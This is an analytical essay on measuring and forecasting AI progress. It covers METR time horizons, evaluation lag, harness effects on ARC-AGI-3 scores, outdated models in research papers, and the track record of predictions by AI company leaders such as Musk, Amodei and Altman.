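METR's finding about training compute does not settle this, because researchers also use a great deal of computation for experiments. If every doubling of experiment compute above its trend speeds up progress by the factor of 1.24 in Ryan Greenblatt's model, extra computation would account for Anthropic's speedup as follows:

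- one doubling above trend: 1.24, which leaves a factor of 1.53 to explain
- two doublings: 1.54, which leaves 1.23
- three doublings: 1.91, which leaves nothing

Without any help from AI, Anthropic would thus need about eight times its usual experiment compute to achieve the whole speedup. Twice or four times as much seems more plausible, and would still mean that AI contributed much less than METR estimates.

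Anthropic had more money to spend. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its revenue is growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. Combined revenue at the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total, not from faster growth at either company.

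If one company starts with revenue of 4 and multiplies it by 3.5 each year, while another starts with 1 and multiplies it by 10, their combined revenue grows by a factor of 4.8 in the first year and 6.2 in the second, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. An industry's capability frontier can accelerate in the same way when a faster company overtakes a slower one.

Imas and Garicano's explanation and METR's are partly linked, since customers pay for better models and their money buys more experiments, but they lead to different forecasts. Progress that depends on spending will slow when the company can no longer raise its budget faster than before, while progress that depends on better AI researchers may speed up further.

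### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Naam objects to the measurements themselves, because tasks a computer can grade are tidier than real work. He prefers the figures OpenAI and Google have published on how often AI succeeds at research tasks inside the companies. OpenAI released its first figures in September 2026, covering January to July, and a longer series with a revised method in November. Google published a similar chart for a single period.

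On Naam's reading, AI succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts that convert ECI scores into METR's time horizons implied roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, too high by factors of 41 and 33. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and an expert who knows the project well may be up to ten times as fast. A task that METR would list at 160 minutes might take one of OpenAI's own researchers 16 minutes. Removing a factor of ten would reduce the gap at OpenAI from a factor of 33 to about 3.3.

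The 80% standard is also very sensitive to tasks that no system could complete, such as those with impossible instructions or broken tools. If 10% of tasks were impossible, a system would have to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. By the earlier formula for tasks of many steps, its measured horizon would then be only 53% of the true one. If 15% were impossible, the measured horizon would be 27% of the true one, and at 20%, the system wouldn't reach the 80% standard at any task length. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for such tasks, and he reports that the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions.

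The most important part of his argument is that the gap widened from June to October. The evidence for this comes entirely from OpenAI, because Google's chart covers only one period. Four months is also only about one doubling on METR's recent trend, and a change in the kind of task researchers give AI could hide a doubling.

Suppose that in June the system succeeds on 90% of easy 16-minute tasks and 50% of hard ones, and three quarters of the tasks are easy. Its overall success rate is 80%. By October it succeeds on 93% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, but its users trust it more and now give it equal numbers of each, so the overall rate falls to 76.5%. Nobody assigned OpenAI's tasks at random, so its records could reflect an effect like this. A benchmark avoids the problem by keeping its tasks fixed, but a fixed set leaves out much of what researchers do.

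METR and Epoch AI share some of Naam's doubts. Both warn that progress may be slower on tasks whose results are hard to check. Benchmarks can understate progress as well as exaggerate it. METR notes that AECI has sometimes grown less than AI's effects in the world, and Rodriguez points out that AECI's mathematics scores have not accelerated much even as AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

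### Disputes about the rate and about the measure

Ord, dprkay and METR use the same scores but disagree about the rate of progress and how much of the rise was a single jump. Naam's figures of nine and 16 minutes concern what to measure. AECI's rate of increase could double at Anthropic while internal tasks at OpenAI became only slightly longer, and both findings would be correct. Showing a contradiction would require a record of Anthropic's internal tasks like the one OpenAI has published.

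A gap in level also affects forecasts differently from a gap in growth. If benchmark tasks and real tasks had the same doubling time of four months, a factor of 33 would be about five doublings, so AI would complete real tasks of a given length about 20 months after benchmark tasks of the same length. With the allowance for expert speed, the delay would be about seven months. Either delay would move a forecast later by a fixed amount. Naam's claim that internal horizons are growing more slowly matters more because, if he is right, the delay would increase every year.

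The speedup is 1.9 when Anthropic is compared with its own past, and 1.4 when the other developers are taken into account. A forecaster estimating when any system will first reach a given level should give more weight to the second figure, because part of the first may be Anthropic catching up. A forecaster asking whether AI has begun to speed up its own development needs Anthropic's history and an account of what else changed at the company.

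Nostalgebraist, like Imas and Garicano, mainly disputes the cause of the acceleration. Agreement about AECI would not settle this, because late reinforcement learning, extra experiments and AI's help could each produce the same slope for a year. The best test would be to take the newest models away from some research teams and compare their progress with that of teams that kept them. Anthropic could also publish how much experiment compute its researchers had each month, which would at least show how much of the speedup is left for AI's help to explain.

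## How the date of an evaluation changes the verdict

People who dispute the pace of AI progress rely on test results, and every result describes AI as it was some time earlier. Evaluation lag is the time between when a capability first exists and when the result people use to judge it is published. The delay is longer for readers, who keep relying on a result long after it appears.

### The parts of the delay

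The delay has four stages. A company may keep a model to itself for months, as Anthropic did with some of the models in METR's report. After release, researchers need time to choose and test a model. Writing and peer review take longer still, and the published result then circulates until a newer one replaces it.

If a capability doubles every T months, a figure that is L months out of date is too low by a factor of

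2^(L/T).

A nine-month delay makes the reader's figure too low by a factor of 2.4 if the doubling time is seven months, and by a factor of 4.8 if it is four months. Because delays add up, the total error is the product of the factors for each delay. The delays in the table are invented but ordinary.

| Stage | Delay | Factor, doubling every 7 months | Factor, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
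| Internal model to public release | 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Release to test | 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Test to publication | 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Publication to the reader's judgement | 4 months | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Total | 15 months | 4.4 | 13.5 |

Someone who only wants to know what the public can use should leave out the first stage.

The first International AI Safety Report, which summarises the science for governments, suffered from this delay. It came out in January 2025 and was meant to be annual, but had to be updated early. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by the report's chair, Bengio, and two lead writers of the 2026 edition, Clare and Prunkl, explains why and reports that the length of software task the best systems complete half the time grew from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August. Anyone still using the January figure in August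 underestimated this length by a factor of at least three. For a seven-month delay, the formula gives a factor of 2 with the slower doubling time and 3.4 with the faster one.

### When the formula fails

The formula doesn't work for percentage scores, which cannot keep doubling. On an index such as the ECI, the correction is added instead of multiplied. If scores rise by 15 points a year, a nine-month delay makes the reader's figure about 11 points too low.

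It also assumes smooth growth. If no company releases a better model during the delay, an old figure for the public frontier is still correct, but a single release can make it wrong immediately. The doubling time itself may be out of date, as it was for people who still assumed a doubling time of seven months after the trend had steepened.

The formula gives too small a correction if the researchers tested a model that was already behind the frontier. In that case, L should start from the date when the best system was only as capable as the one they tested. The formula also needs a doubling time for the ability being tested. METR's figures come mostly from software tasks, so they don't apply to an old result about legal advice or laboratory work.

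Some conclusions hardly depend on AI capability. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) distinguishes the age of a model from what he calls claim currency, meaning how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after the models have changed. A finding about whether students trust AI may hold for years, even though a ranking of models may be wrong after one new release.

### ARC-AGI-3 from March to September 2026

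ARC-AGI-3, the third version of ARC Prize's puzzle test, shows how much a verdict can change in six months. The system being tested plays unfamiliar turn-based games and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of ten ordinary people could finish on their first attempt.

The scoring is severe. If a person completes a level in h actions and the system takes a, the system earns (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap, so taking twice as many actions as a person earns a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more, and the first of five is worth only one fifteenth of a game's score. A system that completed only the first level in four of the 55 test games, as efficiently as a person, would score 0.48%.

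| When | Model | Test setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.4% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's own context management | 99.9% |

In March, a careful reader would have concluded that the best models could barely play such games under ARC Prize's conditions, but would have had reason to doubt that they lacked the ability altogether. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, reports an experiment with a harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. On one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one. On another, it scored 0.0% both ways. ARC Prize concluded that hand-built harnesses measure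 their designers' skill as much as the model's, and kept them out of its official ranking.

She also had no basis for predicting when scores would rise, since a score near zero gives almost nothing to extrapolate from. The next models would not have helped her. GPT-5.5 scored no higher than Opus 4.6, and in May ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined the recorded games to see how the two newer models had failed.

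By late July the March verdict was out of date. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16%, which may have been too low because the foundation had time to test only one level of reasoning effort. A careful reader would now have concluded that AI could learn many of the games but was still far less efficient than people.

Five days later she would have had to qualify that as well. OpenAI pointed out in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long records instead. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that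 the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, and the public games are easier than the private ones that count for the ranking. But ARC Prize's own tests, described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, soon supported the main point. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on reasoning effort. With a harness that used OpenAI's methods of managing context, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting.

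The September verdict therefore depends on what the evaluation is for. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, so it is better for comparing models or tracking progress. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% came from better models. The other harness is closer to how customers use Astra, and the test is saturated on that harness. Nobody knows how the March models would have scored with their makers' own context management, so 0.50% may have understated their abilities too. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

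Much of the apparent surge in scores over the summer is the steep middle of an S-curve. After the conversion ln(s / (1 − s)), the best score rose by about 4.5 units in the four months to late July and 1.4 in the six weeks after that, or roughly one unit a month in both periods. The conversion is rough here because the score measures efficiency as well as success, and GPT-5.5's result shows that progress was uneven.

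### Judging on launch day

Judging a model on its release day avoids delay, but most of the results available then are ones its developer chose to publish. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI gave the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%. Many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW later admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had made this mistake. On the standard harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over Sol, but 37 points smaller than the one in the headlines.

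Readers could have avoided the error at the time. The software developer Simon Willison gave both of Astra's scores in his early notes and described most of the launch benchmarks as self-reported. He also pointed out that Claude Fable 5, the model he considered Astra's main competitor, had no published result on ARC-AGI-3, so the test could not show which was better.

Selective reporting exaggerates progress even if every number is reported accurately. Suppose a company has five equally good measures of a new model, each with a random error of 2 points on a scale like the ECI. If it publishes only the highest, the result will be about 2.3 points too high on average. At 15 points a year, that overstates progress by nearly two months. A company that can also choose the harness and the reasoning effort has more ways to get a high number.

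Waiting for independent tests reduces this error but makes the evidence older. The most useful launch-day result comes from a test that an outsider ran the same way on earlier models, as ARC Prize did with its standard harness.

### A sound trial of older models

Rigorous studies have the opposite problem, because the models they test can be outdated by the time the results are published. Random assignment is the best protection against mistaking the effect of keener or more skilled participants for an effect of AI, but it doesn't prevent this delay. Active Site's randomized trial of laboratory work, which forecasters had made predictions about, took place in mid-2025, and its results came out in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was released that same month, with a time horizon more than three times as long as that of GPT-5, the leading model in August 2025.

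Multiplying the trial's result by three would be unjustified, because progress on software tasks is weak evidence of how much a model helps a beginner in the lab. Newer models could help much more if the participants struggled because they received incomplete or mistaken advice, but may help hardly more than the old ones if the participants lacked manual skill. A trial with one generation of models cannot easily separate these explanations.

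The forecasters who lowered their estimates of outbreak risk after seeing the trial's results were estimating the risk in 2028, when people will have models about three years newer than the ones in the trial, so the trial is weaker evidence about that year than about 2025.

### How old the models in published papers are

The trial was quick by the standards of published research. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), the largest study of this problem, used an AI model to find and classify 18,574 papers on how well language models perform in medicine, law, programming and other fields. It compared the best model in each paper with the best model then available to the public. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) instead measured the time from the release of the newest model named in a medical paper to the paper's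 publication. Iacono did much the same for 40 papers and preprints from a range of fields.

| Study | What it measured | Records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras and Salahshoor | Gap behind the best public model when tested | 12,668 | Median 10.45 ECI points |
| | The same, papers that state a test date | 746 | Median 3.52 ECI points |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | Age of newest named model at publication | 5,775 | Mean rose from 4 months in early 2023 to 18 in mid-2026 |
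| | The same, randomized trials | 58 | Median 21 months |
| Iacono | Age of newest named model at publication | 40 | Median 281 days |

At the frontier's recent pace of about 14 points a year, a gap of 10.45 points is about nine months of progress. The figure is uncertain because only 18% of the papers whose full text was available give the dates of their tests. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. The median gap was 3.83 points if they assumed a full year and 14.84 if they assumed no delay. It was above zero under every assumption, so the papers clearly lag behind the frontier, but the exact lag is unknown.

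The gap also grew by about 4 points a year. Some of it is unrelated to age, because researchers often test a cheaper model when its maker already sells a better one. In about 5% of the papers from early 2026, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older, but most of those papers refer only to "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as GPT-3.5.

The rise from four months to 18 in medicine partly reflects a low starting point, because ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023 and papers about it could not yet be far behind. If researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average model age would have reached almost 33 months. They moved to newer models, but not fast enough to stop the average from rising.

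For randomized trials, a delay of 21 months means a factor of 8 if the doubling time is seven months and 38 if it is four. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the choice of model contributed more to this delay than the time trials take. About 62% of the trials tested a family of models whose developer had stopped releasing new versions, compared with 16% of preprints. Among papers on families still in development, trials used models no older than those in other studies. That comparison includes only 22 trials, so it can't rule out some effect of slow research, but it suggests that a trial could be far more current if its designers chose the newest model at the start or allowed for replacing it during the trial.

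Iacono found a similar difference between journal articles and preprints. The newest model in a journal article was a median of 395 days old, compared with 56 days in a preprint. He picked his 40 records for variety, so these medians do not describe research in general. Even a recent paper can still use old models, as did three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, whose models were between 15 months and two years old.

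Results from old models are most misleading when a paper's conclusion doesn't name the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models in general. A reader in 2026 may then take "AI cannot diagnose this disease" as a statement about current systems when the researchers tested a cheap model from 2024.

Gringras and Salahshoor tested whether papers with negative conclusions used models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, and found no significant difference. They did not rerun any experiments, so they cannot tell how many conclusions a newer model would overturn. Few researchers repeat their tests with a newer model; only three of Iacono's 40 papers clearly did so for any test. Sometimes nobody can repeat the original test either, because companies withdraw old models. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility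 Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examines this problem in 5,242 papers and counts a paper as rapidly outdated if its model is retired within two years of publication.

### An audit of the evidence behind forecasts

Forecasters mostly use benchmark data, which is much more current than the academic literature but has its own gaps. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones from public records but decided that the records could not support the forecast. He instead published an audit of them, covering 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 events, such as releases, test results and corrections, up to August 12, 2026. He identifies three bottlenecks.

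A forecaster who wants to relate capability to training compute needs both figures for the same system, but only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. METR's results were all for closed models, and 19 of the 27 closed models had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. Forecasters therefore have the least evidence about the newest systems, which matter most to a forecast.

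The second is that tests change. Seven systems had results on both the old and new versions of METR's task set, and Costa fitted the line

log₂(new horizon) = α + 1.206 × log₂(old horizon).

A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplied every horizon by the same amount. With a slope of 1.206, a fourfold gap between two systems' horizons on the old version becomes a 5.3-fold gap on the new one. A forecaster who joined the two series without adjustment could see faster growth even if the pace of AI progress had not changed. But with so few systems, the true slope could be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.39, and Costa estimates that detecting a difference of 10% would take about 31 systems.

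Third, METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results, or 73%. Costa calculates that this is equivalent to having 1.85 sources of equal size. Repeated results from METR share the same tasks and methods, so an error in either could affect them all.

The audit is better evidence for the first two problems than for the size of the third. Costa chose systems for an analysis of compute and capability, which made METR's results central from the start. The 52 results also appear to count each of 26 systems twice, once for its 50% horizon and once for its 80% horizon. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 58%. Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and he says his systems are a selected sample, not a census. His criticisms also apply less to the ECI, which links tests through the models they share. The criticisms show that the usual error bars leave out part of the uncertainty,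 not that the forecasts are wrong.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

A dispute in the summer of 2026 concerned METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR scored the model's attempts. The lower figure would put Sol slightly behind Claude Opus 4.6, which came out months earlier, while the higher one would give Sol a time horizon more than 20 times as long as Opus's.

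The two figures differ by a factor of about 25, or 4.6 doublings. That is 18 months of progress if the doubling time is four months, and 32 months if it is seven. The choice of scoring rule therefore mattered more than any ordinary publication delay.

Time horizons become this sensitive when a system can do most of the tasks in the test, because METR then has to extrapolate its fitted curve beyond the longest tasks. Suppose that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success, ln(s / (1 − s)), by 0.6, which is roughly what the 50% and 80% horizons of Claude Mythos imply. A system that succeeds on 60% of eight-hour tasks then has a horizon of about 13 hours. If a different scoring rule reclassifies three attempts in ten and raises the success rate to 90%, the horizon becomes about 100 hours, almost eight times as long. METR had already warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable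 with these tasks, so "270 hours" is best read as a sign that the test had too few difficult tasks to measure the horizon.

### Two changes of mind in one winter

People who follow AI closely can also reverse their judgement within months. Twyman's *Daily AI Report from D.C* recounts two cases from the winter of 2025 to 2026, including that of Andrej Karpathy, a programmer and co-founder of OpenAI. In late October, Karpathy dismissed AI's work as slop and put AGI another decade away. In December he tried the new coding agents, and then wrote that programmers were contributing less and less of the code themselves. He compared the agents to a powerful alien tool and their effect on the profession to a magnitude 9 earthquake.

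Early in 2026, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, looked at the data and concluded that AI was in a slump. Forecasters such as the AI Futures Project had been pushing back their predicted dates. Wiblin later told his listeners that he had been wrong. He named Claude Opus 4.5 as the main breakthrough and recalled that tens of thousands of programmers had spent December telling people that AI agents were now really good.

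Karpathy and Wiblin erred in different ways. Karpathy's October opinion of coding agents was about the tools that existed then, and better ones arrived in November, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Wiblin's opinion was already out of date when he formed it. Opus 4.5, the model that changed his mind, had been public for weeks, but the forecasts he was reading did not yet account for it.

Measured capability changed much less than their opinions. Opus 4.5, released a little less than four months after GPT-5, had a time horizon one and a half times as long. That implies a doubling time of about six months, close to the long-run trend. The agents had probably crossed the usefulness threshold for many programmers at once, becoming reliable enough to be worth using. Wiblin later also cited the faster trend in time horizons, but that trend became clear only with the models of 2026.

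Karpathy got his evidence from personal experience sooner than Wiblin got his from published data, though METR's first trial showed that programmers can badly misjudge how much a tool helps them. Karpathy's reversal was also narrower than it sounds, because his December remarks were about programming. Someone can believe that AI has transformed programming and still expect AGI to take a decade.

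## The public record of founders and company heads

The people who run AI companies can try new systems months before anyone else, so evaluation lag should mislead them least. They also gain more than most forecasters from being believed. Their dated statements give some idea of how early access and this incentive balance out, but only as individual cases, because the press remembers the boldest predictions and nobody keeps a list of the cautious ones.

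### Musk on self-driving cars

Tesla has sold a package called Full Self-Driving since 2016, but in customers' own cars it still needs a driver who watches the road. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has often predicted when it would no longer need one.

| Date of claim | Claim | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
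| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed |
| July 2024 | He would be surprised if Teslas still needed supervision | 2025 | Missed |
| July 2025 | Customers' cars will drive unsupervised in some areas | End of 2025 | Missed |
| 2025 | Half of Americans will have access to robotaxis | End of 2025 | Missed |
| December 2026 | Driverless software will work everywhere on Earth | End of 2027 | Open |

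The 2024 and 2025 claims about unsupervised driving come from ClubAlfa's *Tesla, la guida (davvero) autonoma slitta al 2027*, and the claim about half the population comes from *Tesla-Chef Elon Musk kann seine Versprechen nicht einlösen* (2026). Outsiders can judge these outcomes easily because whether a car needs a driver is a yes-or-no question.

Tesla has both delayed and narrowed its promise of unsupervised driving. In October 2026 its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that customers' cars would drive unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027. But Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, points out that owners will first have to add their cars to Tesla's taxi fleet, which covers small parts of six American metropolitan areas. Some customers paid for unsupervised driving but will not get it. According to UA.News' *Tesla names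 timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*, Tesla has told owners of cars with an older onboard computer that the computer cannot run the unsupervised version, and has announced no clear plan to upgrade them.

Musk was right that driverless taxis were possible. Tesla's taxis had driven nearly two million miles without supervision by the end of September 2026. Google's sister company Waymo was far ahead, with more than 500,000 rides a week in about a dozen American cities, according to *Musk* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa. Some of Musk's error may come from Tesla's reliance on cameras alone, which many experts criticise. Waymo also uses laser sensors.

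Musk's stated confidence is harder to defend. He missed deadlines in three different years. If he had a 90% chance of meeting each one, and the outcomes were independent, he would miss all three only one time in a thousand. In December 2026 he told shareholders that he was 99% confident about 2027, as Ehsan (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*. He added that regulators would decide when people could use the software, so he could claim success even if it were illegal to use in most countries.

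### Musk on AI smarter than any human

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year," as Morris (2024) reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*. BusinessLIVE (2024) quoted a looser answer from the same interview, "probably next year, within two years," which would extend the forecast to spring 2026.

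He conceded the miss indirectly by naming later dates. According to NDTV, he told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that it might happen by the end of that year, and no later than 2027. On August 31 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Three weeks later he gave it until 2028, as Jin (2026) reports in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*.

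In the 29 months between April 2024 and August 2026, Musk moved his deadline back by 24 months, so the predicted date came only five months closer. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, argues that Musk simply pushed the old prediction back. That isn't quite fair, because the new prediction excludes physical work but requires superhuman performance at everything else. Musk's date has also moved in both directions. In 2022 he wrote that he would be surprised if AGI did not exist by 2029, a forecast that may still prove right.

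Marcus, the best-known judge of the 2025 claim, was hardly neutral, since he had predicted with high confidence that AGI would not arrive that year. He afterwards counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (2022), Wadhwa and Marcus had offered to bet against the 2029 forecast. Marcus proposed concrete tests, such as whether a machine could cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, but Musk did not take the bet.

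### Amodei on the share of code

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his most disputed forecast in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and judge whether a design was secure. Fortune (2025) took him to mean 90% of all code produced, and its photo caption omitted the word "may" from his twelve-month forecast.

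The first deadline in Amodei's forecast fell in September 2025. On the broad reading, he was clearly wrong. He had expected AI to write 90% of the code, but Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) puts AI's share of new code at a little over 30% at Google and 20% to 30% at Microsoft. The scorecard is anonymous and therefore a weak source.

Amodei's forecast was much closer for Anthropic itself. According to the same scorecard, he later put the share of AI-assisted code there at 70% to 80%. But in October 2025 he said that the 90% forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code it merged in May. These figures are consistent only if "over 80%" meant well over 80%, or if Amodei was counting something different.

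We could infer little about programmers' work from AI's share of code, even if the figure were accurate. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day, and then an AI system adds 900 more. AI now writes 90% of the code, although the programmer writes as much as before. If the 900 lines are mostly tests and one-off scripts, the product may hardly have changed.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that the company might fail completely at this. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

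Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this ratio shows how much work researchers hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Three days spent on a failed attempt raise the ratio as much as three days spent on a successful one.

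OpenAI's success rates, which are more relevant, generally rose between January and July, but a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take four to eight hours. The definition allows for human direction, so this doesn't contradict it, but it is unclear how much direction a system can need and still be called an "intern".

The goal also differs from a forecast because OpenAI could work towards it. A company that sets a target, controls the budget and chooses the measure can reach the target without having predicted the pace of AI well. The 2028 target will be a better test of forecasting if OpenAI publishes the criteria for meeting it well in advance.

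### Two plans for the spring of 2026

Executives' decisions sometimes reveal their forecasts. In January and February 2026, Meta's leaders planned a reorganisation around AI agents. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, later said they had been "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code and afraid of adapting too slowly. In May, Meta laid off about 10% of its workforce and moved roughly 7,000 people to AI-focused teams.

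On July 2 Zuckerberg told staff that agents had not accelerated over the previous four months in the way he had expected. *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (Paul and Rozen) is based on a recording of the meeting. Nobody outside Meta can check the size of his error, because he had published no figure beforehand. It is also unclear whether he meant the technology itself or its usefulness at Meta, though the latter seems more likely because METR's measurements suggest that capability kept rising that spring. The admission is still unusually credible, since he made it to employees who had just lived through the consequences. He then predicted that Meta would see more significant benefits within three to six months.

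Anthropic made the opposite mistake in the same months by underestimating its growth. In CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*, Amodei said in May that the company had planned for annual growth of up to tenfold. In the first quarter, revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold.

The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, is wrong because the 80-fold figure is an annual rate. It corresponds to growth by a factor of 80^(1/4) ≈ 3 per quarter. The top of Anthropic's planned range, 10-fold a year, implied a quarterly factor of 10^(1/4) ≈ 1.8. After three months, demand was therefore about 1.7 times the highest level in the plan, still enough to leave the company short of computing power. Anthropic tightened usage limits, then rented the entire capacity of a 220,000-chip data centre in Memphis from Musk's company.

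The top of the range, tenfold growth, roughly continued the trend Anthropic had announced in February, when it said its run rate had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. Respondents to the AI Digest survey, who didn't have access to Anthropic's sales figures, underestimated AI revenue in much the same way.

A shortage alone would not prove that Anthropic had forecast badly. Computing power is expensive, and a company that buys far too much may go bankrupt. If each missing unit costs it s in lost profit and each unused unit wastes w, it should buy just enough for

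P(demand ≤ capacity) = s / (s + w).

If buying too much costs three times as much as buying too little, a sensible company will buy an amount that has a 25% chance of being enough, and it will run short three times in four. But Amodei also described the range of growth his company had planned for, and actual growth was far above the top of that range.

### What founders build

Start-up founders make a similar bet with less money. They can build for today's model, adding software to make up for its weaknesses, or for a later model that will not have them. The first kind of product works immediately but may become worthless when the next model comes out, while a company building the second kind may run out of money before its product works.

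In a podcast interview in April 2024, Altman said most founders should assume that models would keep improving, and warned that OpenAI would "steamroll" companies that had built around the current model's flaws. The advice suited OpenAI, which wanted customers who believed in its next model, but the experiences of the following two companies support it.

Jasper sold a writing assistant for marketing that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. Much of its value came from templates that helped people get usable text from a model that was awkward to instruct. Jasper raised $125 million in October 2022. Six weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which anyone could instruct in plain English for free. Jasper laid off staff the following summer and replaced its chief executive in September 2023. It survived by focusing on marketing departments at large companies.

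Chegg sold students answers to homework questions. Its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, told investors in May 2023 that ChatGPT had not noticeably affected new sign-ups early in the year, but that student interest in ChatGPT had surged since March, when GPT-4 came out. Chegg was already building its own service on GPT-4, but it still cut 45% of its workforce in October 2025, blaming AI and a loss of visitors from Google.

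The self-driving start-up Argo AI had a sound idea but failed because its backers expected the technology too early. In 2017 Ford announced a $1 billion investment in Argo and expected to bring the technology broadly to market by 2021. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo, and it closed. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless cars at scale were still a long way off. Waymo had made a similar bet, but, as Ehsan notes, its parent company could keep funding it from the profits of Google's other businesses.

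Founders can use the doubling time of AI time horizons (the length of tasks that systems can complete) to estimate the risk of running out of money before AI can do what their product needs. If a product needs four-hour tasks and current systems can do half-hour ones, the founder has to wait for three doublings, which take 12 months if the doubling time is four months and 21 months if it is seven. A company with money for 18 months survives in the first case but fails in the second, even if the founder was right about what AI would eventually do.

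Companies that build models have an advantage in forecasting progress. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has said that his team designed it for the model they expected to have six months later. Cursor, a rival start-up, relied heavily on other companies' models and could not know their release schedules as well. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some customers came to prefer Claude Code for its ability to work as an agent. Cursor still kept many customers.

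These cases are easy to find but hard to interpret. A founder whose company fails for ordinary reasons may prefer to blame a new model, and a product that a new model improved doesn't make the news.

### Why the record is hard to score

Some predictions are too vague to be clearly proved wrong. In early 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, predicted that within 18 months AI would reach human-level performance on most if not all professional tasks done at a computer, according to GlobalCapital's *The economy is now a huge VC bet* (2026). When the deadline arrives in the summer of 2027, the prediction could be right for "most" tasks but wrong for "all". Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* joked that billionaires had redefined "superintelligence" to mean smart glasses.

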